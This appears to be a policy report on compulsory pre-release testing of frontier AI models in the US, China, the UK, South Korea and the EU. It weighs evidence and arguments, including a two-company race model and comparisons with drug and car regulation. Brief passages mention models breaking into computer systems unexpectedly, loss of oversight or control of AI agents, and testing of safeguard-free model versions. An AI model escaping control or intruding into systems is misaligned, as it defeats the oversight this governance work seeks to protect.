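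This still isn't licensing in the ordinary sense, because no rule makes every leading developer wait for permission. OpenAI didn't need any to launch GPT-6 Astra in September. But the administration has shown that it can stop a particular model when it wants to, without first testing it or publishing a reason. Federal testers still can't demand a model from a developer that refuses. The United States therefore has some of the power of an approval system without the routine evaluation that is supposed to inform approval decisions.

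### The September accord and after

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the accord calls for internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards, and that the White House was considering making these commitments binding. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

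The accord is voluntary and relies on auditors rather than government testers. However, the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such promises can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A company that ignored its own commitments might therefore find its behaviour harder to defend.

In an executive order signed that day, Trump also told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is presumably why CAISI became CAISSI. The order places no duties on companies, but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition of the technology. A new definition could change which products existing laws cover if Congress adopted it.

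On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Bills before Congress would replace voluntary testing with legal duties.

Administration officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and set its first deadlines, which CNA lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It must also announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, apparently in response to the summer's break-ins. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim"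 to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review whether they have kept to the accord.

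## What do China, the United Kingdom and South Korea require?

China requires companies to test many of their AI services and file them with the state before the public can use them. South Korea requires reports on the models that took the most computing to train. The United Kingdom requires neither, although its testers have produced much of the published evidence on what frontier models can do.

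### China: a test of what the model will say

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, issued in 2023, apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization", according to Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. The measures require providers of these services to carry out a security assessment and complete a filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, keeps the registers of algorithms and models.

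A public chatbot easily fits that description. Whether the rules apply depends on a service's audience, not on training compute, so they can cover a small company's chatbot but not a far more capable model that only its developer's staff use.

The national standard GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets out the assessment method and has been in effect since 1 November 2025. The T means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But one of its stated purposes is to support filing, so a company that has to file has good reason to follow it. Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

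The work starts with the training data. Before collecting material from a source, such as a website, a provider checks a sample, and it must drop the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters whatever it has collected. To test the model, the provider builds banks of questions, puts a random selection to the model and scores the answers. The standard gives these minimum figures:

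| Check | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Not applicable | 4,000 items of each type by hand; 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand; 98% by software |
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand; 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

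Providers run the content check on the model's raw output, before any filter, so they can't pass by filtering out bad answers. The model can still refuse, because refusals are part of what the provider is measuring. China's output checks include nothing like UK AISI's tests with refusals switched off.

The test includes questions that a model should answer because a provider could otherwise pass by making its model decline anything political. These questions must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model must give acceptable answers to nearly all of them.

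The standard is based on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a February 2024 technical document that requires providers to submit their own assessment report when they file. Providers must also have a procedure for repeating the assessment after an important update, but they do the retesting themselves.

The standard sets requirements for providers but does not say how much of the testing officials should repeat. It also serves as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators. Its methods include typing test questions into the service, interviewing staff and reading training records, all of which a regulator could do.

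### Are catastrophic risks covered?

The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups. The first covers violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. The second covers nine kinds of discrimination, the third covers commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and the fourth covers harm to people's health, reputation or privacy. The fifth covers inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

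Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard. Its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* found that an earlier draft focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable. That includes criticism of the party's monopoly on power, but also bullying and hate speech, which many other governments would like chatbots to avoid too.

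None of the 31 risks specifically concerns biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or breaking some other law, but a provider could meet the minimum figures without asking a question about nerve agents. The standard's requirements omit the 2024 document's instruction to pay close attention to long-term risks, though providers do have to audit their code and check regularly for backdoors. The question banks don't have to test for the weakness that CAISI found in Kimi K3's safeguards against cyberattacks.

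Adding a few weapons questions wouldn't be enough, because the standard averages results across the whole question bank. In the smallest bank allowed, which has 2,000 questions, 50 might concern one particular risk. A model that gave a harmful answer to all 50 and a clean answer to everything else would score 97.5 per cent, well above the pass mark of 90. Chinese regulators would be very unlikely to accept that result for subversion. But if they added biological weapons to the list and scored it the same way, a model could fail every question on the subject and still pass. Averaging is reasonable for offensive remarks, where one bad answer does limited damage, but it suits weapons advice poorly because an attacker may need only one useful answer.

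It is also unclear how strictly companies follow the standard. In the introduction to its translation, CSET questions whether regulators can enforce the more demanding parts, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they replace their models.

Carvao sees a similar pattern in Washington's testing agreements, since both governments want to examine powerful models before their public release. But he stresses that China's system is tied to information control. The two countries' methods also differ, which matters as much. China has shown that a state can impose a standardised check on public AI services before launch using few resources of its own, with the provider doing much of the work. This is little evidence of whether other governments' experts could spend weeks probing every frontier model for dangerous abilities.

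### The United Kingdom: testers without powers

By contrast, the UK AISI has expert testers but no statutory power to make developers deal with them, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The parliamentary committee also found that Britain's regulators can't test AI systems before release or stop a release that poses unacceptable risks. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

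An arrangement like this depends on the developer's goodwill, and in 2026 it also depended on the US government's. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By 12 October, UK AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says this followed work with both the developers and the US government.

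A British law could have compelled a reluctant company, but it would have been much less useful against one whose own government had forbidden it to cooperate.

The governing Labour Party's manifesto included a commitment on the safe development and use of frontier AI, according to a witness's evidence to a committee, published by UK Parliament. The promised bill was repeatedly delayed. The witness expected the consultation on it to be delayed into the following year, and feared that the bill would be too narrow to deal with systems already in use, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling in October 2026 to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

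On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from several parties and both houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that high-risk systems could need approval before release. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights* that a new statutory body would be able to test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. The government's reply was due by 14 November.

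As written, the committee's plan would take Britain from no duty to the heaviest one, approval. But the committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. A system that sorts job applications could be high-risk on those grounds without being near the frontier, and testing it for bias takes different skills from testing whether a model can break into a network. The committee also proposed prohibiting the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, with details to follow a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

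The government chose a smaller step. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it would consider new protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament. He told developers they should not release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks, but he had no power to enforce this. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, noted that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

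A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill, and accounts of it differ widely. Smith's (2026) opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their models and penalise those that refuse. On her reading, the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a more modest stated aim of understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring.

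In *Cyber security*, Miller also describes a narrow clause that lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

If Smith is right, Britain is about to gain something close to access on demand. The narrower reading has better support because it matches the government's stated aim and Miller's account of the clause. But ministers plan to set the details later through secondary legislation and consultation, so the final power could be wider than it looks. Neither reading involves routine testing before release.

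Some members of the House of Lords wanted to go further. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for UK AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single cyber regulator, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. The government resisted a single regulator.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham took a more urgent tone on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He proposed four international guardrails, including one that would let independent experts check whether developers are managing their risks. Yet he left testing in Britain voluntary, only asking the companies to be transparent and offering them UK AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

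### South Korea: reports above a threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Parts of the act cover the labelling of AI products and "high-impact" uses in sensitive fields. The part on frontier models applies from 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). California uses the same threshold.

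Above that line, developers need a risk management plan and measures to protect users, both covering the system's life cycle. They must also submit the results of this safety work to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, which describes the draft rules. The ministry then decided to finalise the decree largely as drafted, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

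Korean officials therefore routinely receive information about the largest models, but not the models themselves. A ministry official who doubted a developer's results could look for gaps in the report, but the reporting duty would not let the official query the model. It is less clear whether the ministry's general powers to investigate companies would allow this.

The duty has critics on both sides. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), written while the decree was a draft, criticized "process-heavy reporting rather than performance-based oversight". ITIF, a Washington think tank, does not favor government testing. Its leader, Daniel Castro, warned that review before release could make American innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley", as Carvao reports. But regulators can't oversee performance unless somebody measures it, so ITIF's complaint is partly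 an argument for tests.

In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Min called the framework "largely an empty shell" that shields companies from any real burden. Enforcement in the first year partly supports this criticism. The ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement and temporarily suspended fines, so a developer that submits a sparse report currently risks little.

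### Five jurisdictions compared

The table gives the position in December 2026. The American row covers federal rules only.

| | Duty | Timing | Form of access | Power to stop release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessment and filing for public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Before launch; the provider reassesses after important updates | Provider's own assessment report; the standard leaves officials' testing open | A covered service must complete its filing |
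| European Union | Give access when the Commission requires it for a particular model | From release in the EU; doubtful before then | Up to source code, weights and the access employees have | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| South Korea | Manage risks, protect users and report, above 10²⁶ FLOP | Throughout the system's life cycle | Results sent to the ministry, without the model | No approval needed before release |
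| United Kingdom | None; UK AISI tests by agreement | Before and after release | Whatever the developer agrees to | None |
| United States | None; CAISI and other agencies test by agreement | Before and after release | Whatever the developer agrees to, including versions with few guardrails | None based on testing, though export controls took two models off the market in June 2026 |

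## Why compel what leading developers already offer?

The leading American developers already let government experts test their models, sometimes in depth. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models that don't refuse requests, along with the written reasoning of its monitor for biological misuse. The institute found over a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products and filters in response. UK AISI has now evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. A legal duty is worth having only if it adds something to this voluntary testing.

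### How the case developed

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for compulsion in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They started from three problems: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the abilities spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. They thought that voluntary standards would help but probably wouldn't be enough, and that a regulator might need powers to demand information, inspect sites, require audits and punish companies that broke the rules.

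They were more cautious about licensing, which they considered warranted only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. They also wanted early investment in standards, better tests and expert staff, because premature rules could lock in the wrong requirements. Several contributors worked for AI companies. One, Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, is now UK AISI's chief technology officer, according to The Star.

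In a memo for Third Way, Sexton was by August 2026 asking for a power to keep models that fail their tests off the market, which the 2023 paper had held in reserve. Although he concedes that catastrophic harm from AI is still theoretical, he says the capabilities already exist, especially in hacking, and UK AISI's cyber results support him on that. But he also says CAISI has too little money to assess models systematically, so the testing capacity that Anderljung and colleagues wanted isn't there yet. He wants Congress to create the duty to submit models and fund the testers at the same time.

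### Access that can disappear

In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, without giving it to UK AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

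Comparable American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the 2023 paper who has since left OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity than CAISI.

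Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico story cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (published in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the policy hadn't stopped UK AISI from testing GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month.

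The White House relented in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. But Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

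Access can also come late or be too short. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, by which time Mythos 5.1 was already out. UK AISI got Astra before release but ran short of time.

Nobody outside government can say how typical these cases are. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

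The episodes show that voluntary access is fragile, but they are weak evidence that a new law would help. A British statute would have done little against the White House's request. An American statute would have more force over American companies, but American testers kept their access without one. The case for an American law therefore depends mainly on what could happen. As Sexton says, a lab can withdraw at any time. It has most reason to do so when it expects a bad result, which is also when the public most needs the test. A law would also cover developers that have never signed an agreement.

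Opponents reply that cooperation produces better access than compulsion. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, observes that the major developers have generally not objected to government access. He wants Congress to increase CAISI's funding and keep the relationship friendly rather than rely on penalties as Europe does. This argument has some merit. When CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day, and a statute can't easily produce such a quick response. A company that fears a fine might send every answer through its lawyers and supply only what the law requires.

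Europe's experience can't settle the matter, because the Commission has not yet announced an evaluation under its compulsory power. But the reply applies only to a law that replaces the voluntary agreements. Legislators could instead guarantee a minimum of working access and let companies and testers agree on more. Some companies might then cut access back to the minimum. That would be a real loss, though a smaller one than no access to a model that its developer wants to hide.

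### Who should judge the model?

A developer has a reason to interpret its own test results favourably, since a bad result could delay its launch by weeks. Hatheway adds that few outsiders are equipped to check those results. She writes that nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go into industry. She sees even Anthropic's decision to withhold the first Mythos as a reminder that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives.

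She compares AI with medicines, whose makers must run clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration. The drug company runs the trial and the agency examines the data, so the comparison supports compulsory test standards and a government right to see the records, but not necessarily government staff running the model.

Private evaluators could also do the testing. METR already has pre-release access at OpenAI and Anthropic, though it accepts computing credits from the labs it works with. Hatheway says organisations without such a relationship often can't get full access. She would like a network of university and non-profit institutes with their own computers and funding. She doesn't regard CAISI as independent, partly because it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" within government.

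Sexton considers a commercial version, in which the government would license independent verification organisations. These organisations might keep decisions away from the White House, but the labs would pay them, and he warns that badly designed ones could become rubber stamps. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, such an organisation would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether a model should be blocked.

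A developer's conflict of interest is a reason to have someone outside the company run the tests, but opponents of government testing are right that this person needn't be a government official. The conflict is still a reason for compulsion, because an evaluator who needs the developer's invitation isn't fully independent. The law could require developers to admit a qualified private evaluator instead of a government one.

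### What only governments know

The case for having officials do the testing is stronger where they know things that companies don't. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a capability should count as dangerous only if the model significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. To judge that, a tester has to know what hostile states and criminals can already do, and much of that knowledge is classified.

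If a model proposes a way round some obstacle in making a weapon, a company's scientists can check whether the idea appears in published papers. But they may have no way to know that the same obstacle defeated a real weapons programme, which would make the model's answer far more serious. Similarly, an intelligence agency may know that hackers already use a method that a company thinks is new. Sexton therefore wants the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security involved in any evaluation. He notes that private verification organisations would find it harder to get classified information, so his argument is a partial answer to the case for leaving evaluation to them.

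Officials might, however, test only for national security risks. The June 2026 executive order covers hacking alone, and CAISI's listed priorities leave out loss of control. Hatheway wants evaluators to look at privacy and the integrity of information as well, and an intelligence agency is poorly suited to evaluating either. This is a good reason to limit what officials test, and private evaluators could cover the rest, but it doesn't show that officials shouldn't test at all.

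Governments' classified knowledge also doesn't by itself justify a legal duty to submit models. CAISI can already test in classified settings by agreement, and governments could give security clearances to some company staff. Classified knowledge does make it more harmful for governments to lose access to models, so the argument for compulsion depends on how likely that loss is.

Governments also have their own interests. The American official quoted by Politico said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the new models. That is a sensible use of early access, but it differs from judging whether a model is safe for the public. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the question of who may use these models is moving from open politics into national security. Compulsory submission to an intelligence agency, with secret thresholds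 and results, would push it further in that direction.

### Two companies racing to release

Testing takes time, and a company that waits for a test may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Companies A and B have equally good models ready on the same day. The market is worth 10 units of profit, and if they launch together they get 5 each. If only one waits for a government test, the other launches first and takes 2 units from it, for a split of 7 to 3. Each untested launch also carries some risk of a serious accident. On average, that risk costs the company responsible and its rival 1 unit each, because customers lose trust in both. For simplicity, the test is free and removes the risk.

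| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| **A skips the test** | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B tests, A gets 6 by skipping and 5 by testing. If B skips, A gets 3 by skipping and 2 by testing. A does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both skip and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had tested. (The table leaves out the public's losses from an accident.)

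Now suppose the law fines a company 2 units for skipping. If B tests, A gets 4 by skipping and 5 by testing. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 2 by testing. Both companies therefore test, and each gets 5 without paying a fine. Without the law, both would have skipped and got 3.

More generally, let g be the profit a company gains by launching before its rival, and c the average cost to the company of its own untested launch. Skipping testing is profitable when g is greater than c, and a fine must exceed g − c to change the company's decision. In the example, g is 2 and c is 1, so any fine above 1 is enough.

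The formula also shows why companies might test without a law. If the test is short, or runs alongside the developer's own tests, a company gains little by skipping it to launch first. With g at 0.5 and c still at 1, a company that skips while its rival tests gets 4.5, less than the 5 it would get by testing. The leading developers may be in roughly this position today. Giving the government access for a week or two is a small burden for them, and they can cite the results in a system card.

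So the race suggests that voluntary tests will tend to stay short, because g grows with every week of delay, but it doesn't prove that voluntary testing will collapse. UK AISI's full expert probing and human studies can take several weeks, and a company that waited for them could give its rival a month's lead. Compulsion therefore adds the most where a thorough test would delay a launch.

Only a duty to test before release would have this effect. If a regulator can demand access only after launch, neither company has to wait, and the one that hurries keeps its advantage. The duty also has to bind both companies, since a rival the law doesn't cover would still gain by skipping the test.

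### Would a statute treat companies alike?

Finally, Sexton objects to how differently officials treated Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. He wants Congress to write rules that apply to every frontier developer, with evaluations as transparent as practicable and decisions that expire and can be reversed. Companies could then prepare for a known process, and customers would have some reason to trust the result.

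Castro expects the opposite, arguing that once companies need permission to release a model, technical decisions become political ones. He asks readers to imagine how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases. Sexton admits that this administration or a later one could misuse such authority.

Castro's objection is a good one against requiring approval, but it has much less force against testing without a veto, because an official who can only report a bad result has less to bargain with. Castro also overlooks how much informal power the White House already has. Even so, a testing statute wouldn't ensure the even-handedness Sexton promises unless Congress also limited the White House's other powers over developers. Officials could test every model in the same way and then use export controls against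 the one whose maker they disliked.

Access on demand lets a regulator choose which developers to examine, so it needs published grounds and stated reasons for each request, as in the EU. Routine testing of every model above a set threshold leaves less room for favouritism.

### What the public has told pollsters

American polls have found majority support for government review, but the figures that Anderljung and colleagues cite are old. In a January 2022 poll, 52 per cent supported what the paper summarises as a regulator "providing pre-approval of certain AI systems, akin to the FDA". An April survey, apparently from 2023, found 70 per cent support. The wording of the questions may have differed, so the gap isn't good evidence of a trend.

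The 2022 question was about approval, so it didn't measure support for testing without a veto. Hatheway cites a more general finding from a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that 54 per cent of people are wary of AI. These answers help explain why politicians want to act, but they aren't evidence that a government test would make a model safer.

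## Would compulsory evaluation delay releases, protect large companies or miss foreign models?

Mandatory testing before release would make every company wait. Opponents say the wait would deprive the public of useful products, that large developers would cope with it better than small ones, and that models built abroad would not be subject to it.

### How long would the wait be?

Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to ITIF, argues that government review is too slow for AI. Developers often produce a new model within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He expects companies to experiment less if they need permission. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, predicts that mandatory vetting would barely improve security and would significantly harm innovation and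 competition. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider requiring approval a sound policy but warn that administrative procedure may be too burdensome for such a fast-moving technology.

All three are writing about approval, which makes a developer wait until an official says yes. A duty to submit a model for testing can have a deadline instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and a developer can release a model if CAISI doesn't finish in time. The American AI Security Act has a similar provision that applies after 30 or 60 days, though carrying out the NSA's recommendations could take longer.

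Deadlines can slip, as they did with American medicines. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days. But reviewers could restart the 60 days by declaring an application incomplete, and by the late 1950s the average review took about seven months. An AI law would therefore need to specify when the 30 days begin and whether testers can pause the count if they consider their access inadequate.

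### What drug approval cost and prevented

In 1962 Congress ended that default and required companies to prove that a new drug worked as well as that it was safe. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated that patients lost far more in effective drugs than they saved on ineffective ones, a loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. According to the economics website Econlib, Peltzman found that the number of effective new drugs fell from an average of 43 a year in the decade before the law to 16 a year in the decade after. Developing a drug had once taken a couple of years, but by 1976 it took most of a decade, according to the Cato Institute.

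The law may not have caused the whole decline. Companies may already have found the easier drugs, and they had reason to be more careful after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. A bigger problem with applying the result to AI is that Peltzman measured the benefit as money saved on drugs that didn't work, whereas government AI testers look for models that could help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network. His study provides good evidence that long trials are expensive, but little evidence about the value of catching a catastrophic product.

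Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States, and people often credit the FDA's tests for that. The Cato Institute, a critic of the agency, points out that the drug was still under review when its harms became known, and thinks the FDA would probably have approved it eventually. If that is right, the delay protected Americans by letting them learn from countries that had approved the drug sooner. An AI developer can get some of this benefit by giving a model to a few organisations first. But if only a government laboratory uses the model during the delay, nobody learns how it behaves in ordinary use.

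Medical devices provide newer evidence. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared established types of device that the FDA had moved to lighter regulation with types it had left alone. Lighter regulation led to more and better innovation and brought in new firms, and severe adverse events did not increase. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, reports that new products rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5 for devices that left the strictest category, but he describes the results on adverse events as mixed and somewhat noisy. Rogers calls the case for review before sale "compelling" when a technology is high-risk and radical. A new frontier model fits that description better than a familiar device does, so his findings support relaxing the rules later more than they support never having them.

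The comparison with drugs also fails in several ways, as Carpenter and Ezell explain in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). A drug is an identifiable molecule, but developers and customers can retrain a model or build new software around it, so a regulator has to decide which changes create a new product. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur from large trials. AI testers have no comparable list and often can't estimate the probability of the harms they can imagine. An unapproved drug does little harm while it sits unused, whereas a thief could copy an unreleased model's weights and use them.

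Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the required experiments, not from the agency's decision. AI evaluations usually take days or weeks, while clinical trials take years, so compulsory testing is unlikely to delay models nearly as long as drug approval delays new drugs. Such short tests also can't be expected to give as much assurance as a drug trial.

### What aircraft and cars add

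The FAA's five-to-nine-year certification process overlaps with much of the time a manufacturer spends designing and test-flying an aircraft, so the finished aircraft waits for only part of that period. Aircraft designs also stay in use much longer than AI models. Airlines have flown versions of the Boeing 737 since the 1960s, so a five-year review takes up a small part of a design's commercial life, but it would outlast several generations of AI models.

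American carmakers don't need safety approval from the government before they sell a new car. Since 1966 the federal government has set safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. The regulator buys and tests some of the cars on sale, and it can order a recall if it finds a defect. This approach adds little delay, but people may get hurt before anyone notices a defect. Takata's airbags, which could explode and spray metal fragments, killed more than two dozen people in the United States. Carmakers began recalling them in 2008 and were still replacing them more than 15 years later.

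A hosted AI model is much easier to recall than a car. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide less than seven hours after receiving the government's letter. Testing after release, with a power to withdraw the model, could therefore work well for harms that build up gradually or that a company can reverse. It would come too late if somebody had already used the model to help make a biological weapon, and withdrawal would not work for weights that people had downloaded.

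### What does a 30-day test cost?

How much a delay would hurt a developer depends mainly on whether its rivals have to wait too. The table shows how much of a model's time as the market leader the developer would lose if its rivals did not have to wait, counting each month as 30 days.

| Wait | Where the figure comes from | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
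| 14 days | Limit some industry officials wanted | 12% | 8% |
| 30 days | June 2026 executive order | 25% | 17% |
| 60 days | American AI Security Act, with its extension | 50% | 33% |
| 90 days | Draft order of May 2026 | 75% | 50% |

These shares help explain why the industry fought over the length of the window. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump postponed the May order after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

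If every developer waits, the loss is smaller. Suppose a model would have launched on day t₁ and a better one on day t₂, and a test delays both by d days. The first model still leads for t₂ − t₁ days, because its successor is also late. The public gets each model d days late, but the delay doesn't grow with each generation. This assumes that developers keep working on the next model during the test. If they need revenue or feedback from the current model first, the delays could add up.

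A government test can also overlap with the developer's own. If a company would have held a finished model for 21 days for its own checks, a 30-day government test that starts on the same day delays the release by only nine days. But testers would need a version very close to the final one, or they would have to repeat some of the work.

Delaying updates could do more harm than delaying launches. The American AI Security Act would require another review before a developer deployed a model with "substantial modifications", according to MeriTalk. Unless the rules exempted urgent repairs, a company that found a security hole might have to leave its customers exposed for a month while officials examined the fix. A testing law should let developers repair flaws as quickly as OpenAI did in ChatGPT Agent.

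### When defenders have to wait

Delays also hurt customers, some of whom work in cybersecurity and use models to protect other people. By the evening of 14 June 2026, more than 40 security leaders had signed an open letter against that month's suspension of Fable 5, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The number soon passed 100, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026).

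The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought Fable 5 had alarmed officials because it could write a "proof of concept", which shows that an attacker could exploit a flaw. Criminals can turn proofs of concept into working attacks, but defenders use them to understand what to fix. The signatories said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could do the same thing. If so, the suspension took a tool from law-abiding users while leaving attackers with several alternatives.

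But these experts were protesting the sudden withdrawal of a product people already relied on. A wait before launch doesn't break anything customers have built, and it can help defenders if they get the model before attackers do. The June order's trusted-partner stage is meant to give defenders this head start, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A large bank or power company might use the time to find and fix flaws in its systems. A small hospital probably wouldn't be a partner, but it would benefit if the partners fixed software it also used.

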